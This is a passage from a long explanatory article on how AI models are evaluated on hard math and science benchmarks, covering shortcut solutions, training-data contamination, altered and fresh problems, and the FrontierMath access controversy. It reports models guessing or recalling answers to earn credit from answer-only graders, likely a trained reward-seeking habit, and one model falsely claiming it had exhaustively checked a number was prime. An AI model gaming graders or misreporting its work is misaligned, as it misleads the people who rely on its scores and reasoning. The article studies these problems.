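- 37.4% of solutions to problems from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard questions across many disciplines.

These percentages cover all solutions, including wrong ones, even though the formal definition of a shortcut solution requires a correct answer. The comparison is also uneven, since only leading models did the easy problems. If we count only the newest and best model of each family, the rise is smaller but still large, from 2.2% to 16.1% to 26.3%.

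### What it does to the scores

A benchmark score counts only correct answers, so the share of correct answers that came from shortcuts matters more. The next table covers the 3,528 solutions to olympiad and HLE problems. The last column shows the score after removing every correct answer that the panel flagged.

| Model | Score | Correct answers flagged as shortcuts | Score without them |
|---|---|---|---|
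| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 19.5% | 30.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 11.0% |
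| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

The adjustment moves GPT-5.5 from first to third and Gemini 3.1 Pro from fifth to second. Part of Gemini's advantage may come from the voting rule. No model judges its own work, so only two judges voted on Gemini's solutions, and both had to agree to flag one. The rule also favours Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2.

The two weakest models have the highest flagged shares, but the other nine show no clear trend, so the data only partly support Ren and colleagues' conclusion that the share grows steeply as models get weaker. Shortcuts lead to correct answers more often in stronger models. GPT-4.1's shortcuts did so 7% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.7, the table's figures and the model's overall rate of flagged solutions imply that shortcuts were right about 43% of the time and clean solutions about 42%.

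Newer versions often took fewer shortcuts. The rate fell from 49.5% with GPT-5.1 to 37.0% with GPT-5.4. It also fell from 50.3% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 20.4% with Opus 4.7, then rose to 35.2% with Opus 4.8. Ren and colleagues suspect that training causes these shortcuts, because a model rewarded only for a matching final answer always does better by guessing and checking than by giving up. They did not test this explanation.

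### How far to trust the judge

The panel agrees with the human experts on 75% of solutions, a modest gain over the 65% for a judge that called every solution clean. In mathematics the panel does well, with 80% agreement against 54% for such a judge. In chemistry its agreement is 65%, slightly below the judge's 67%, so the mathematics results deserve much more trust than the chemistry results.

The panel found 61% of the shortcuts that the experts confirmed, and it also flagged 17% of the solutions that the experts considered clean. Some shortcuts go undetected because they look like derivations. In one solution, a model wrote that it had checked exhaustively that a number was prime. An automatic judge accepted this, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was $23^2 \times 1867$.

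Ren and colleagues treat all their rates as lower bounds because the panel missed 40 shortcuts and raised only 32 false alarms. Those counts alone don't justify this, because the labelled sample contained unusually many shortcuts. With the same error rates, the panel would overcount whenever the true rate was below about 30%. However, the researchers' separate estimate, which accounts for how they drew the sample, raised the three models' rate in mathematics from 31% to about 37%, and the rates in physics and chemistry by more. The panel therefore probably undercounted overall, but this is less certain for any single model. Nobody measured how often two experts would give the same solution the same label.

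The rates also do not apply to FrontierMath, which Ren and colleagues did not audit. They accepted numerical answers within 5% of the reference answer, but FrontierMath requires an exact match, so some shortcuts that received credit in their study would have failed there.

### Telling models not to take shortcuts

Ren and colleagues also tried telling models to derive their answers. They tested four versions of this instruction on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using hard problems. One listed forbidden shortcuts. Another required a proof that the answer was the only possible one. A third explained how the solution would earn credit but allowed an exhaustive search where that was the proper method. The strictest told the model to commit to a method first and then mark each key step as derived or guessed. All four versions allowed the model to decline to answer if it had no rigorous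 solution.

Without any instruction, the models scored 41.5%, or 34.7% without the flagged answers. With the strictest instruction, the models declined 22.5% of the problems and their score fell to 33.3%, while the score without flagged answers fell much less, to 31.3%. The third version lowered the ordinary score the least, to 39.8%, and the score without flagged answers rose slightly, to 35.1%.

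Most of the points that disappeared had therefore come from shortcuts, and the models could rarely replace them with a derivation. They did so more successfully on math olympiad problems, where the instruction to prove uniqueness raised the score without flagged answers from 51.9% to 56.2%. The strictest instruction also suppressed some honest solutions, mainly from Claude Opus 4.7, whose score without flagged answers fell from 41.2% to 33.0%. A benchmark that used such an instruction would still need someone to read the solutions and check whether the model followed it.

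### The form of the answer

Difficulty doesn't explain all the variation. The panel flagged 42% of solutions to HLE's mathematics problems but only 16% of solutions to PHYBench, a physics benchmark also among the hardest in the study. PHYBench asks for symbolic formulas, while many HLE problems ask for a whole number or the name of an object. Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that whole numbers and names are easier to search for and check. However, the two benchmarks also differ in subject, and models took fewer shortcuts in physics generally.

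If the suggestion is right, it complicates the advice from the study of guessing. A 20-digit integer and a long formula both make $g$ tiny, but a program can often test millions of integers against a problem's conditions, and searching through formulas that way is harder. Asking for a formula still doesn't prevent a model from remembering one, which was the most common shortcut in physics.

### The argument over FrontierMath scores in 2025

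Mathematicians were arguing about what FrontierMath's scores meant well before anyone had measured shortcuts in this way. OpenAI reported 25% for its model o3 in December 2024, and soon afterwards over 32% for the smaller o3-mini when it could use Python. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, at first expected a model with o3's score to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where every answer needs a proof. But a former IMO silver medallist who tried o3-mini on school competition problems found it weaker than a good ninth-grader, and knew of no recent IMO problem it could solve.

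The medallist blamed the format of the answers. In competitions with numerical answers, the main idea is usually obvious to anyone who has seen enough similar problems, and the hard part is calculating correctly. Such problems are surprisingly hard to make creative. FrontierMath's problems were meant to be creative, but perhaps many were more routine than they looked. OpenAI's figures seemed to fit this explanation, since o3-mini solved 28% of the Tier 3 problems, barely less than its overall score. On this view, a model could score well on FrontierMath and still be unable to write proofs.

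Glazer replied that the high score came from a setup unavailable to the public. In Epoch's own test, o3-mini had scored 11%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons for such gaps: OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computing time, or tested on a different selection of problems. Glazer had also read the extremely long reasoning traces, the model's written working, from the high-scoring run. In them, the model challenged its own reasoning, caught many errors and fabrications, and backtracked until it found an approach it was confident in.

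That is good evidence against luck, and it weakens the comparison with the public version of o3-mini. The medallist accepted it as a reason to think better of the model. But it doesn't resolve the complaint about proofs, because a model can be confident in a pattern it has never proved. Outsiders also couldn't judge for themselves, because the problems were private. One FrontierMath contributor treated resistance to guessing as a critical constraint on every problem, but another, the mathematician Daniel Litt, wrote that he had not fully taken in the requirement.

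Later that year, Grok 4 showed a similar gap. It averaged 88% on three school competitions with short answers. On the 2025 IMO, where experts graded the proofs, it scored 12%, or 21% with a prompt that encouraged longer answers. Many of its attempts contained only a final answer. Epoch AI rates IMO problems as considerably harder than those in the other competitions, so the need for proofs explains only part of the gap.

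### How models solved the problems

In 2025, Epoch carried out two studies, one for xAI and one for Google, that examined the solutions themselves. Newer models have long since overtaken the ones studied, but the studies provide rare evidence of how models reach correct answers.

Grok 4 preferred long calculations. One competition problem asked for the probability that a line through two random points in a regular hexagon crosses a pair of opposite sides. The official solution builds up from triangles to rectangles to the hexagon, while Grok 4 placed the hexagon on a grid and computed a quadruple integral. Epoch AI found this less illuminating but perfectly sound, and noted that a contestant would hardly have had time for it. Because the calculation establishes the answer, it isn't a shortcut in Ren and colleagues' sense.

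An IMO problem about a snail called Turbo gave a much worse result. Turbo has to cross a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns with hidden monsters, and the solver must find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees success. The answer is 3. Grok 4 gave that answer in several of ten tries, with a strategy that fails whenever the monsters in two neighbouring columns are diagonally adjacent. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that Google's model made almost the same mistake. It answered 3 in four of ten tries, and its reasoning was wrong every time. FrontierMath's rules would exclude an answer as small as 3, so this failure is weak evidence about FrontierMath scores.

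Deep Think solved a variant of one of FrontierMath's public problems, which concerns a simple procedure for partly sorting a list. A solver can either find the relevant formula in a 2020 paper or derive it again. Deep Think sometimes remembered the formula but named the wrong paper. When it tried to derive the formula, it succeeded only by computing values for small lists and guessing the general rule. Epoch AI notes that the benchmark's real problems are harder than this one and that their authors designed them to resist such extrapolation.

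Epoch also compared Deep Think's results with the ratings that problem writers for Tiers 1 to 3 had given their own problems. The model did worse on problems that needed more background knowledge (a correlation of −0.22) or more precise calculation (−0.24). The correlation with creativity was only −0.09, weak enough to be due to chance. Epoch's explanation is that knowledge can replace creativity, because a model that has read more of the literature has less to invent. The figures are only a rough guide, since problem writers find it hard to rate problems consistently.

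For Tier 4, the best evidence comes from comments by the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Jonathan Novak said that Deep Think had solved his problem with exactly the approach he had in mind. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports more mixed reactions to GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 15 of the 48 private problems. Jay Pantone judged its solutions to two of his problems valid, but said that both used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. Ken Ono was generally favourable but found the written explanation somewhat lacking in rigour. After the model answered his problem correctly, Joel Hass proposed a harder version that a lucky guess at the first would not have helped with, and the model solved that too.

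### When a shortcut is a fault

Mathematicians also take these shortcuts. They compute small cases, look for patterns and rely on conjectures long before they can prove them. A model that finds the right formula from six cases has done something useful. FrontierMath also permits more than an exam would. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem after apparently finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Exam supervisors would be expected to prevent this, but in research it would count as a good literature search.

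Whether a shortcut is a fault therefore depends on what the test is meant to measure. Ren and colleagues accept this. An early version of their audit flagged 75.5% of the solutions to questions that test knowledge, because those questions are meant to be answered from memory. The correct answers to Pantone's two problems are legitimate if a FrontierMath score measures only whether a model with a computer and a library can find the answers to hard, well-defined questions, but they are weaker evidence that the model understands why those answers are right.

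The comparison with working mathematicians is limited, because a mathematician who conjectures a formula still has to find out whether it is true, and that is much of the work. On a benchmark, the problem's author has already done this, so the grader can confirm a correct conjecture at once and give the model the same point as if it had proved the result. Research problems have no reference answer, so if a model is right 80% of the time but can't identify which answers are right, a mathematician still has a lot of checking to do.

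Grading only the final answer still catches a shortcut when the plausible conjecture is false. Models kept getting one Tier 4 problem wrong. Its author, quoted by Epoch AI, thought they had made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it. He had met the same question in his own research, where he needed a proof, and found that the truth was more subtle.

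## Problems absent from the training data

Long answers are hard to guess, but a model can still recall one if its training data contained it often enough. Using problems that were not in that data protects against this. The benefit depends on how much contamination raises scores.

### Exact copies

Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't compare a contaminated model with a clean version of the same model. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* by training dozens of models from scratch. They mixed between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set (5,000 competition problems with worked solutions) into ordinary training text. The models were tiny by current standards, with between 34 million and 344 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Each model then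 wrote solutions to the test problems, and a program checked the final answers.

Models with ten or fewer copies of the test in their training data scored about as badly as clean models, which had never seen it. At about 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. The researchers then reworded the problems without changing the numbers, or changed only the numbers. Either change brought scores back to almost exactly zero, the level of the clean models.

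These models had memorised text without learning any mathematics from it, perhaps partly because they were so weak. A model that can't solve any competition problems has little ability to build on, and a larger one might learn more from the same data.

The contamination was also probably heavier than a real training set would contain by accident. A hundred copies of the test set come to about 140 million tokens, roughly 2% of the training text for the largest model. The effect at full scale is unclear, because larger models gained more from a given number of copies, but training for longer on fresh text reduced the gain.

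Contamination can also be present without showing up in the score. The researchers measured each model's loss on the reference solutions, meaning how badly it predicted their text token by token, and fitted the results to

$$L = E + C_0\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ is the computing used in training and $E$ is a floor that no amount of computing would get below. For clean training data they estimated $E$ at 3.59. Almost all the contaminated models got below this floor, even with a single copy of the test set, although a single copy hardly moved their scores.

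Language models usually choose each token with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, and this randomness can disrupt memorised solutions. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. Long solutions suffered most, because a model reciting a long text can go wrong at any token. This effect gives less protection to a benchmark that grades only final answers, since a model may remember just the answer.

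### Soft contamination

Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose data is public, for semantic duplicates, which are reworded equivalents of test problems. They converted the benchmark problems and about 260 gigabytes of that data into lists of numbers that represent meaning, retrieved the training items closest to each problem, and had another language model judge which were duplicates.

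Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems in a set from CodeForces, a programming contest site. The filters that developers normally use, combined, removed only 11% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. The best single filter removed 6.5% for CodeForces.

The figures depend on a broad definition of a duplicate, which includes training problems that are more general than the test problem. MBPP also consists largely of stock tasks such as flattening a list, which any big collection of code will contain. Harder CodeForces problems were less likely to have a duplicate, so the rate for research-level mathematics is probably much lower.

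To measure how duplicates affect scores, the researchers split each of three benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves, whether the training items were exact copies or semantic duplicates. On MBPP, exact copies raised accuracy by 17 points on the half they came from and 9 points on the other, while semantic duplicates raised it by 2 and 7 points respectively. Training on texts that merely resembled MuSR problems made almost no difference.

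These experiments used far more duplicates than training data normally contains. The researchers repeated the MuSR experiment with four duplicates in every 10,000 training items, their estimate of the natural rate. Accuracy on the problems without duplicates still rose by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3 and two Qwen models. Removing the duplicated problems from a benchmark would not correct for this gain, because it extends to problems that were not in the training data in any form.

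The result has some weak points. The researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR problems in the data they searched, so they may occur naturally at a rate close to zero. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the worked answers in the training items, and some of the gain may come from imitating it. The claim that the gains don't carry over to related benchmarks is also weakly supported for MuSR. Olmo 3 scored only 28% on the related benchmark, where random guessing gets about 24%, so a small improvement in reasoning might not have shown.

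### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task describes a real problem in a project's code, and the model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. The projects and their programmers' fixes are public, and AI developers often train models on this kind of code.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task. GPT-5 was given the original fix and had up to 15 turns to draw out details that the other model could only know from training. A separate model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when GPT-5 had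 given it only the task's ID.

Having seen the tasks also seems to have helped models solve them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it had learned about the parameter from a later version of the software.

OpenAI didn't estimate how many points this was worth, but it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. It recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro, where its audit found rarer and milder contamination. (OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken.)

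### New problems written by experts

The most direct way to get an unseen problem is to write one, as contributors to FrontierMath, CritPt and First Proof do. Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for CritPt problems: a web search must not turn up the final answer, and a solver must be able to derive it from public knowledge. CritPt's contributors mainly used three methods, sometimes in combination. A pendulum can illustrate these methods, though the actual problems are much harder.

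1. **Alter a published result.** A pendulum of length $L$ that hangs from a fixed point makes small swings with angular frequency $\sqrt{g/L}$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Now hang it from a cart of mass $M$ that rolls freely. If the bob has mass $m$, the frequency becomes $\sqrt{g(M+m)/(ML)}$, and the memorised formula gives a wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues compare such problems to a follow-up project in research.
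2. **Apply a known method to a particular system.** The standard method for small swings works for any system close to a stable balance. An author can choose an unusual arrangement of masses and springs and ask for its lowest frequency. The solver has to adapt the method to the constraints of that arrangement.
3. **Ask for an intermediate step that a paper leaves out.** A paper may state how the period changes for large swings without showing the integral behind it. The solver then has to understand the calculation well enough to fill the gap.

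Most of the problems relate to their authors' own publications. Some also draw on failed attempts and tedious calculations that researchers rarely write up. Zhu and colleagues think such details are unlikely to appear in later papers, which should keep the problems new for longer.

When CritPt came out in 2025, GPT-5 scored 5.7% without tools, about 10% when it could run code, and 12.6% when it could also search the web. The small gain from searching suggests that the answers were hard to find, although the gain would also be small if GPT-5 was bad at finding useful papers.

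The pendulum on a cart is a standard exercise with a published answer, so it would fail CritPt's first condition. An author who didn't know this might think it was new. Experts are much less likely to make that mistake in their own specialty, but they can still miss earlier work, such as the 2011 preprint that apparently helped GPT-5.4 Pro with a Tier 4 problem.

Even a truly new problem can usually be solved with a known technique. CritPt's second condition guarantees this by requiring that problems be solvable from public knowledge. A model may therefore have been trained on several papers that apply the right technique to similar systems. This helps much less than training on a semantic duplicate, because the model must still recognise that the technique applies and carry it out correctly. The amount of reasoning required depends on how far the problem departs from the published case.

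### Varied versions of known problems

Writing problems takes experts a long time, so some designers change existing ones instead. For example, if a problem asks for the last digit of $7^{100}$, a designer can change the exponent or a condition such as the base. In base nine, the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 7, 4, 1, so the answer is 7. A model that has memorised the four-digit cycle for base ten can handle any exponent in that base, but it will get the base-nine version wrong.

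*Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) automates changes to the names and numbers in maths problems. It uses 522 problems set between 1938 and 2023 in the Putnam, a North American university competition. It adds a small final step to 221 of them so that a program can mark the answer. Even before the names and numbers change, this step makes remembering the published answer less useful to a model.

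The researchers then picked 100 problems to vary, avoiding those whose solutions depended on the particular numbers. A Python script for each problem renames the variables. In 37 cases it also changes the constants and the answer, while the other 63 variants keep the original answer. The researchers also reworded the problems. Each run of the scripts produces a new set of 100 problems, and the researchers tested models on five such sets.

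One problem from 2011 concerns "growing spirals", a type of path through points with whole-number coordinates. It asks how many points $(x,y)$ with both coordinates between 0 and 2011 can't be the end of such a path. The variant calls the points $(w,v)$ and replaces 2011 with 4680, which changes the answer from 10,053 to 23,398.

Of the 21 models tested, 18 scored lower on the variants than on the same 100 problems in their original form. The table gives some of the results.

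| Model | Original problems | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 51% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | 19% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 7% |

(The paper's abstract gives o1-preview a drop of 19.6 points, which doesn't match these results.)

### Memorisation or harder variants

Gulati and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the models had memorised the originals. To test this, they trained a model further on original problems. Its score on the originals rose from 23% to 80%, while its score on the variants rose only from 12% to 33%. The gap grew from 11 points to 47, so memorisation can produce a gap of this kind.

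Such gaps may not all come from memorisation. A new constant can make a calculation longer. Competition writers also tend to choose numbers that work out neatly, and the replacements may not. The 63 variants with unchanged constants avoid both problems, but the reported averages combine them with the other 37. Unfamiliar wording might also confuse a model that never memorised the original.

The averages could also hide some memorisation, because a model that recognises one of the 63 problems despite the new names and wording can still answer correctly from memory. Only the other 37 variants would reveal such memorisation.

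A fairer test would apply the same kind of script to problems that appeared after a model's training. If the model's score falls just as much between those problems and their variants, the variants are harder. Schaeffer and colleagues had a similar control because they could test clean models on the same altered problems. Outsiders can't train a clean version of GPT-4o, but they can use new problems. Using more than 100 problems would also help, because Gulati and colleagues' error bars reflect differences between the five sets of variants, not the choice of problems.

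Variation has a deeper limit, which the spiral problem illustrates. If $N$ is the largest coordinate, the published solution counts five groups of excluded points:

$$(N+1)+N+N+(N-1)+(N-2) = 5N-2.$$

This gives 10,053 for $N=2011$ and 23,398 for $N=4680$. A model that remembers the argument can answer every variant by putting in the new number, without working out which points to exclude. The scripts can produce endless new answers, but they all come from one template. In the training experiment, the 21-point rise on the variants may reflect templates that the model learned from the originals. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) object to altered problems because the solver can reuse the same pattern of reasoning.

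Changing a condition can break the template, but then a script can't easily calculate the new answer. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes BrokenArXiv, which avoids this problem by taking theorems from the abstracts of recent papers and altering each one to make it false, for instance by reversing an implication. The model is asked to prove the altered statement and passes if it responds that the statement is false or that it can't give a proof.

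GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time, the next best model passed 38%, and many scored below 20%. A model can fail by recognising the topic and writing something that looks like a proof without noticing the altered condition. The test can't replace an ordinary mathematics benchmark, because a model that declined every request would score 100%.

### Problems from new competitions

Mathematics competitions provide a regular supply of new problems, which their organisers have already checked for originality. MathArena, a project based at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, uses them to test models before the problems can enter the training data. Balunovic and colleagues describe the procedure:

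1. They choose demanding competitions in advance, such as AIME and HMMT, a harder American school competition.
2. As soon as a competition publishes its problems, they copy them into a standard format and check them by hand for errors.
3. They run the models within a few hours or days, with four attempts at each problem, and report the average.
4. A program compares the final answers with the official ones. A language model repeats the comparison, and a person looks at any disagreement. Human experts grade competitions that require proofs.
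5. They publish the models' solutions and mark any model that came out after the competition.

A model tested within a few days of the problems' publication is unlikely to have been trained on them. A developer could in theory add the problems in that time, but training normally takes much longer.

MathArena also examines whether models score higher on older competitions because the problems were in their training data. The AIME 2024 problems may have been easier than those of AIME 2025, so MathArena adjusts for difficulty by comparing the scores of human contestants at the same rank in both years. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 problems than expected from this comparison, and one early model, QwQ-32B-Preview, scored about 40 points higher. The differences were much smaller for HMMT, which is less well known and so less likely to be in the training data. The method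 assumes that a harder set of problems affects models and people in the same way, which is only roughly true, but differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain an excess of 40 points.

New competition problems can still resemble old ones. A search of the web found similar versions of 8 of the 30 problems from AIME 2025, and of 1 of the 30 from HMMT 2025. The first AIME problem asks for all number bases $b$ above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base $b$, these are $b+7$ and $9b+7$, and someone had already asked on the website Quora when $b+7$ divides $9b+7$. Since

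$$9(b+7)-(9b+7)=56,$$

Since $b+7$ must divide 56, the only possible bases are 21 and 49, and the requested sum is 70. Balunovic and colleagues found that the problems with online versions were mostly easy ones and didn't affect the overall results. Someone is more likely to have thought of an easy problem before, so such overlap should be rarer in hard competitions.

The guarantee also applies only to models that existed on the day of the competition. GPT-5 had the best average in the 2025 competitions with numerical answers, at 91%, but it came out months after they took place. To test a newer model on problems it can't have seen in training, the researchers have to wait for the next competition.

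By 2026 the competitions had become too easy. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME and HMMT, and 98% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires proofs. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 100% on AIME 2026. AIME and HMMT took place in February, before GPT-5.5 came out, so these scores don't rule out contamination.

Another result makes it unlikely that memorised problems explain most of this progress. The researchers gave the December 2025 Putnam competition problems to systems that were already available and sent the systems' proofs to the official graders. A system built on DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants.

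MathArena keeps some of the hardest competition problems in a set called Apex, which contains 12 problems from 2025 that every model tested in August of that year failed to solve. Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 81% on them by June 2026. The problems had been public for most of a year by then, so Apex offers difficulty but lacks the main advantage of a new competition, which is that its problems are too recent to be in the training data.

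### Questions from new papers

Research papers are a larger source of problems with known dates. MathArena's ArXivMath takes questions from the abstracts of mathematics papers posted in the previous weeks. A language model writes a question with a definite answer. It then checks that the question is clear and complete, that earlier work doesn't already imply the answer, and that the paper's authors have relevant expertise. A person reviews the questions that remain. The set had 103 questions from the first four months of 2026, and GPT-5.5 answered 74% of them correctly.

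The answer to each ArXivMath question is in a public abstract, so the researchers turn off web search and other tools, even though searching is a normal part of research. CritPt can allow searching because its answers aren't online. Results can also circulate before the paper appears, for example in a talk or a thesis, and a language model checking for earlier work won't always find them.

Anyone can use the same method to make questions from older papers and then train a model on them. A dataset on Hugging Face, whose page links to *Beyond Benchmarks*, contains questions made this way. One, from a 2010 paper on a branch of algebraic geometry, asks for the dimension of a certain category, which is 2. Training on thousands of such questions could teach a model mathematics, but it could also teach it what kind of answer an abstract is likely to contain. In the second case, the model's score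 would rise on next month's questions even though all of them were new.

### How a new problem stops being new

A problem is new only relative to a particular model's training data. Once a benchmark's designers publish a problem, people copy it, discuss it and post solutions, all of which may end up in the next model's training data. A model with web access can find the answer even sooner. Withholding the official answer delays its appearance online, but other people can solve the problem and post their own answers.

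Test problems can also end up in training data by mistake, even when developers try to keep them out. Spiesberger and colleagues found that data used to train Olmo 3 contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test problems in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Olmo's developers had reported the model's score on that benchmark, and they have since corrected the error. Outsiders could find the error only because the training data was public.

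OpenAI recommends that designers put published problems behind a password or add a canary string, unique text that developers can search for to remove the file from their data. A canary string works when developers search for it and the file has been copied in full. Someone who explains a problem in their own words on a forum will probably leave out the string, and the usual filters are poor at finding reworded problems.

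Keeping problems unpublished avoids most of these routes, but a benchmark can still become less reliable with repeated use. Balunovic and colleagues point out that developers may choose between versions of a model, or adjust its settings, according to its score on a test. If a developer tries twenty versions and keeps the one with the highest score, part of that score is luck on those particular problems, even if none of them were in the training data.

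## Keeping problems and answers secret

If nobody publishes a problem, a model can't find it on the web or pick it up from ordinary training data. But the author has to show the problem to reviewers, and someone must send it to the model. Everyone who handles it could leak or use it.

### Who sees a private problem

A mathematician writes the statement and solution of each FrontierMath problem. Epoch AI set strict rules for the mathematicians who wrote Tier 4 problems. According to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, they signed a nondisclosure agreement that allowed them to communicate only through the messaging app Signal. They could not use email because a language model might scan the messages and train on them. At the Berkeley meeting in May 2025, the mathematicians worked in groups of six to finish the last problems.

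The groups wanted problems that they could solve but OpenAI's model o4-mini couldn't, so they tried their ideas on it. This meant they were giving draft problems to an AI company's model, even though they were avoiding email to keep the problems secret. OpenAI was paying for the benchmark and would receive many of the problems anyway, but not all.

Other mathematicians then review the problem, so they see the solution too. Epoch's staff keep both, and the funder receives whatever its contract allows.

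When Epoch tests a model, the problem statement usually goes to the company that runs it. Developers rarely let outsiders run their best models, because that would mean handing over the weights, the numbers that make up the model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explains that weights can cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, and that developers also cite national security and misuse as reasons to guard them. Epoch therefore sends most problems through an API, an interface that lets its software send requests to the company's. For three models that had no API at the time, Epoch entered the Tier 4 problems by hand in the web apps of OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models could search the web, so parts of a problem may also have reached search engines as queries.

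When a model's weights are public, an evaluator has more choice about where to run it. Epoch AI ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 on servers owned by another company, Fireworks, "for data security".

The table shows who had access to the private problems before the June 2026 update. The figures for OpenAI come from Epoch AI.

| Who | Statements | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | All | All |
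| OpenAI, Tiers 1 to 3 | All 290 | 237 |
| OpenAI, Tier 4 | 28 of 48, and the other 20 when Epoch tests OpenAI's models | 28 |
| Other developers | Those Epoch sends to their servers in a test | None |
| Outside hosts such as Fireworks | Those Epoch sends in a test | None |

*Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) cites earlier work that names two ways test data gets into training data, through text collected from the web and through calls to a closed API. An API request doesn't include the reference answer, but the company running the model could still obtain it. The company receives its model's attempt, which may be correct, and it could give the problem to a stronger model or a hired mathematician. A contract can forbid the company to keep the requests or train on them, though the evaluator normally can't check whether it complies. Jacovi and colleagues, in *Stop Uploading Test Data in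 Plain Text* (2023), advised evaluators not to test closed models unless the owner lets them exclude their data from training.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot version of FrontierMath. OpenAI then commissioned 300 problems, which it owns. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that Epoch needed permission from OpenAI to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked before the launch in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and a FrontierMath score of over 25%. Epoch then publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support, but did not say that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to the solutions.

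In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch AI complained online that contributing mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing it earlier. Epoch later admitted that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying for the work, and that many of them had not known even that. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part.

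Epoch's first statements about a holdout set were confusing. Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set it hadn't seen. Epoch later explained that it was still preparing the set, which would have 50 problems, and that OpenAI would get the statements but not the solutions. The o3 score had therefore come out before Epoch could check it on problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that OpenAI had secretly paid for the benchmark, received privileged access in return, and then used its copy to assess its own model.

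Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems. Critics wanted the promise in writing. One contributor doubted that a written promise would help much, since outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI kept it, and developers sometimes train on test data without noticing. Olmo 3's developers unknowingly trained it on test data from ZebraLogic.

A promise not to train on the problems also leaves other uses open. The discussion under *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* raises the possibility that OpenAI used the problems to check a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution and can help to train other models. A developer could also run many experimental models on the problems and keep the methods that worked best, without training any of those models on FrontierMath solutions.

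The OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese replied that OpenAI had not used any FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. This is more plausible because Elliot Glazer joined the project only in September 2024, three months before OpenAI announced o3, which left little time to build a model around the problems.

Epoch ran its own test after o3's public release in April 2025, and the model scored lower than OpenAI had reported. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reported that OpenAI's figure was probably an upper bound, from a version with more computing power than the public one. OpenAI had also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. Because the tests differed, the lower score isn't evidence that OpenAI had trained on the benchmark, but it does show that outsiders could learn little from a score measured by the company that owned the problems.

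### What a holdout set can detect

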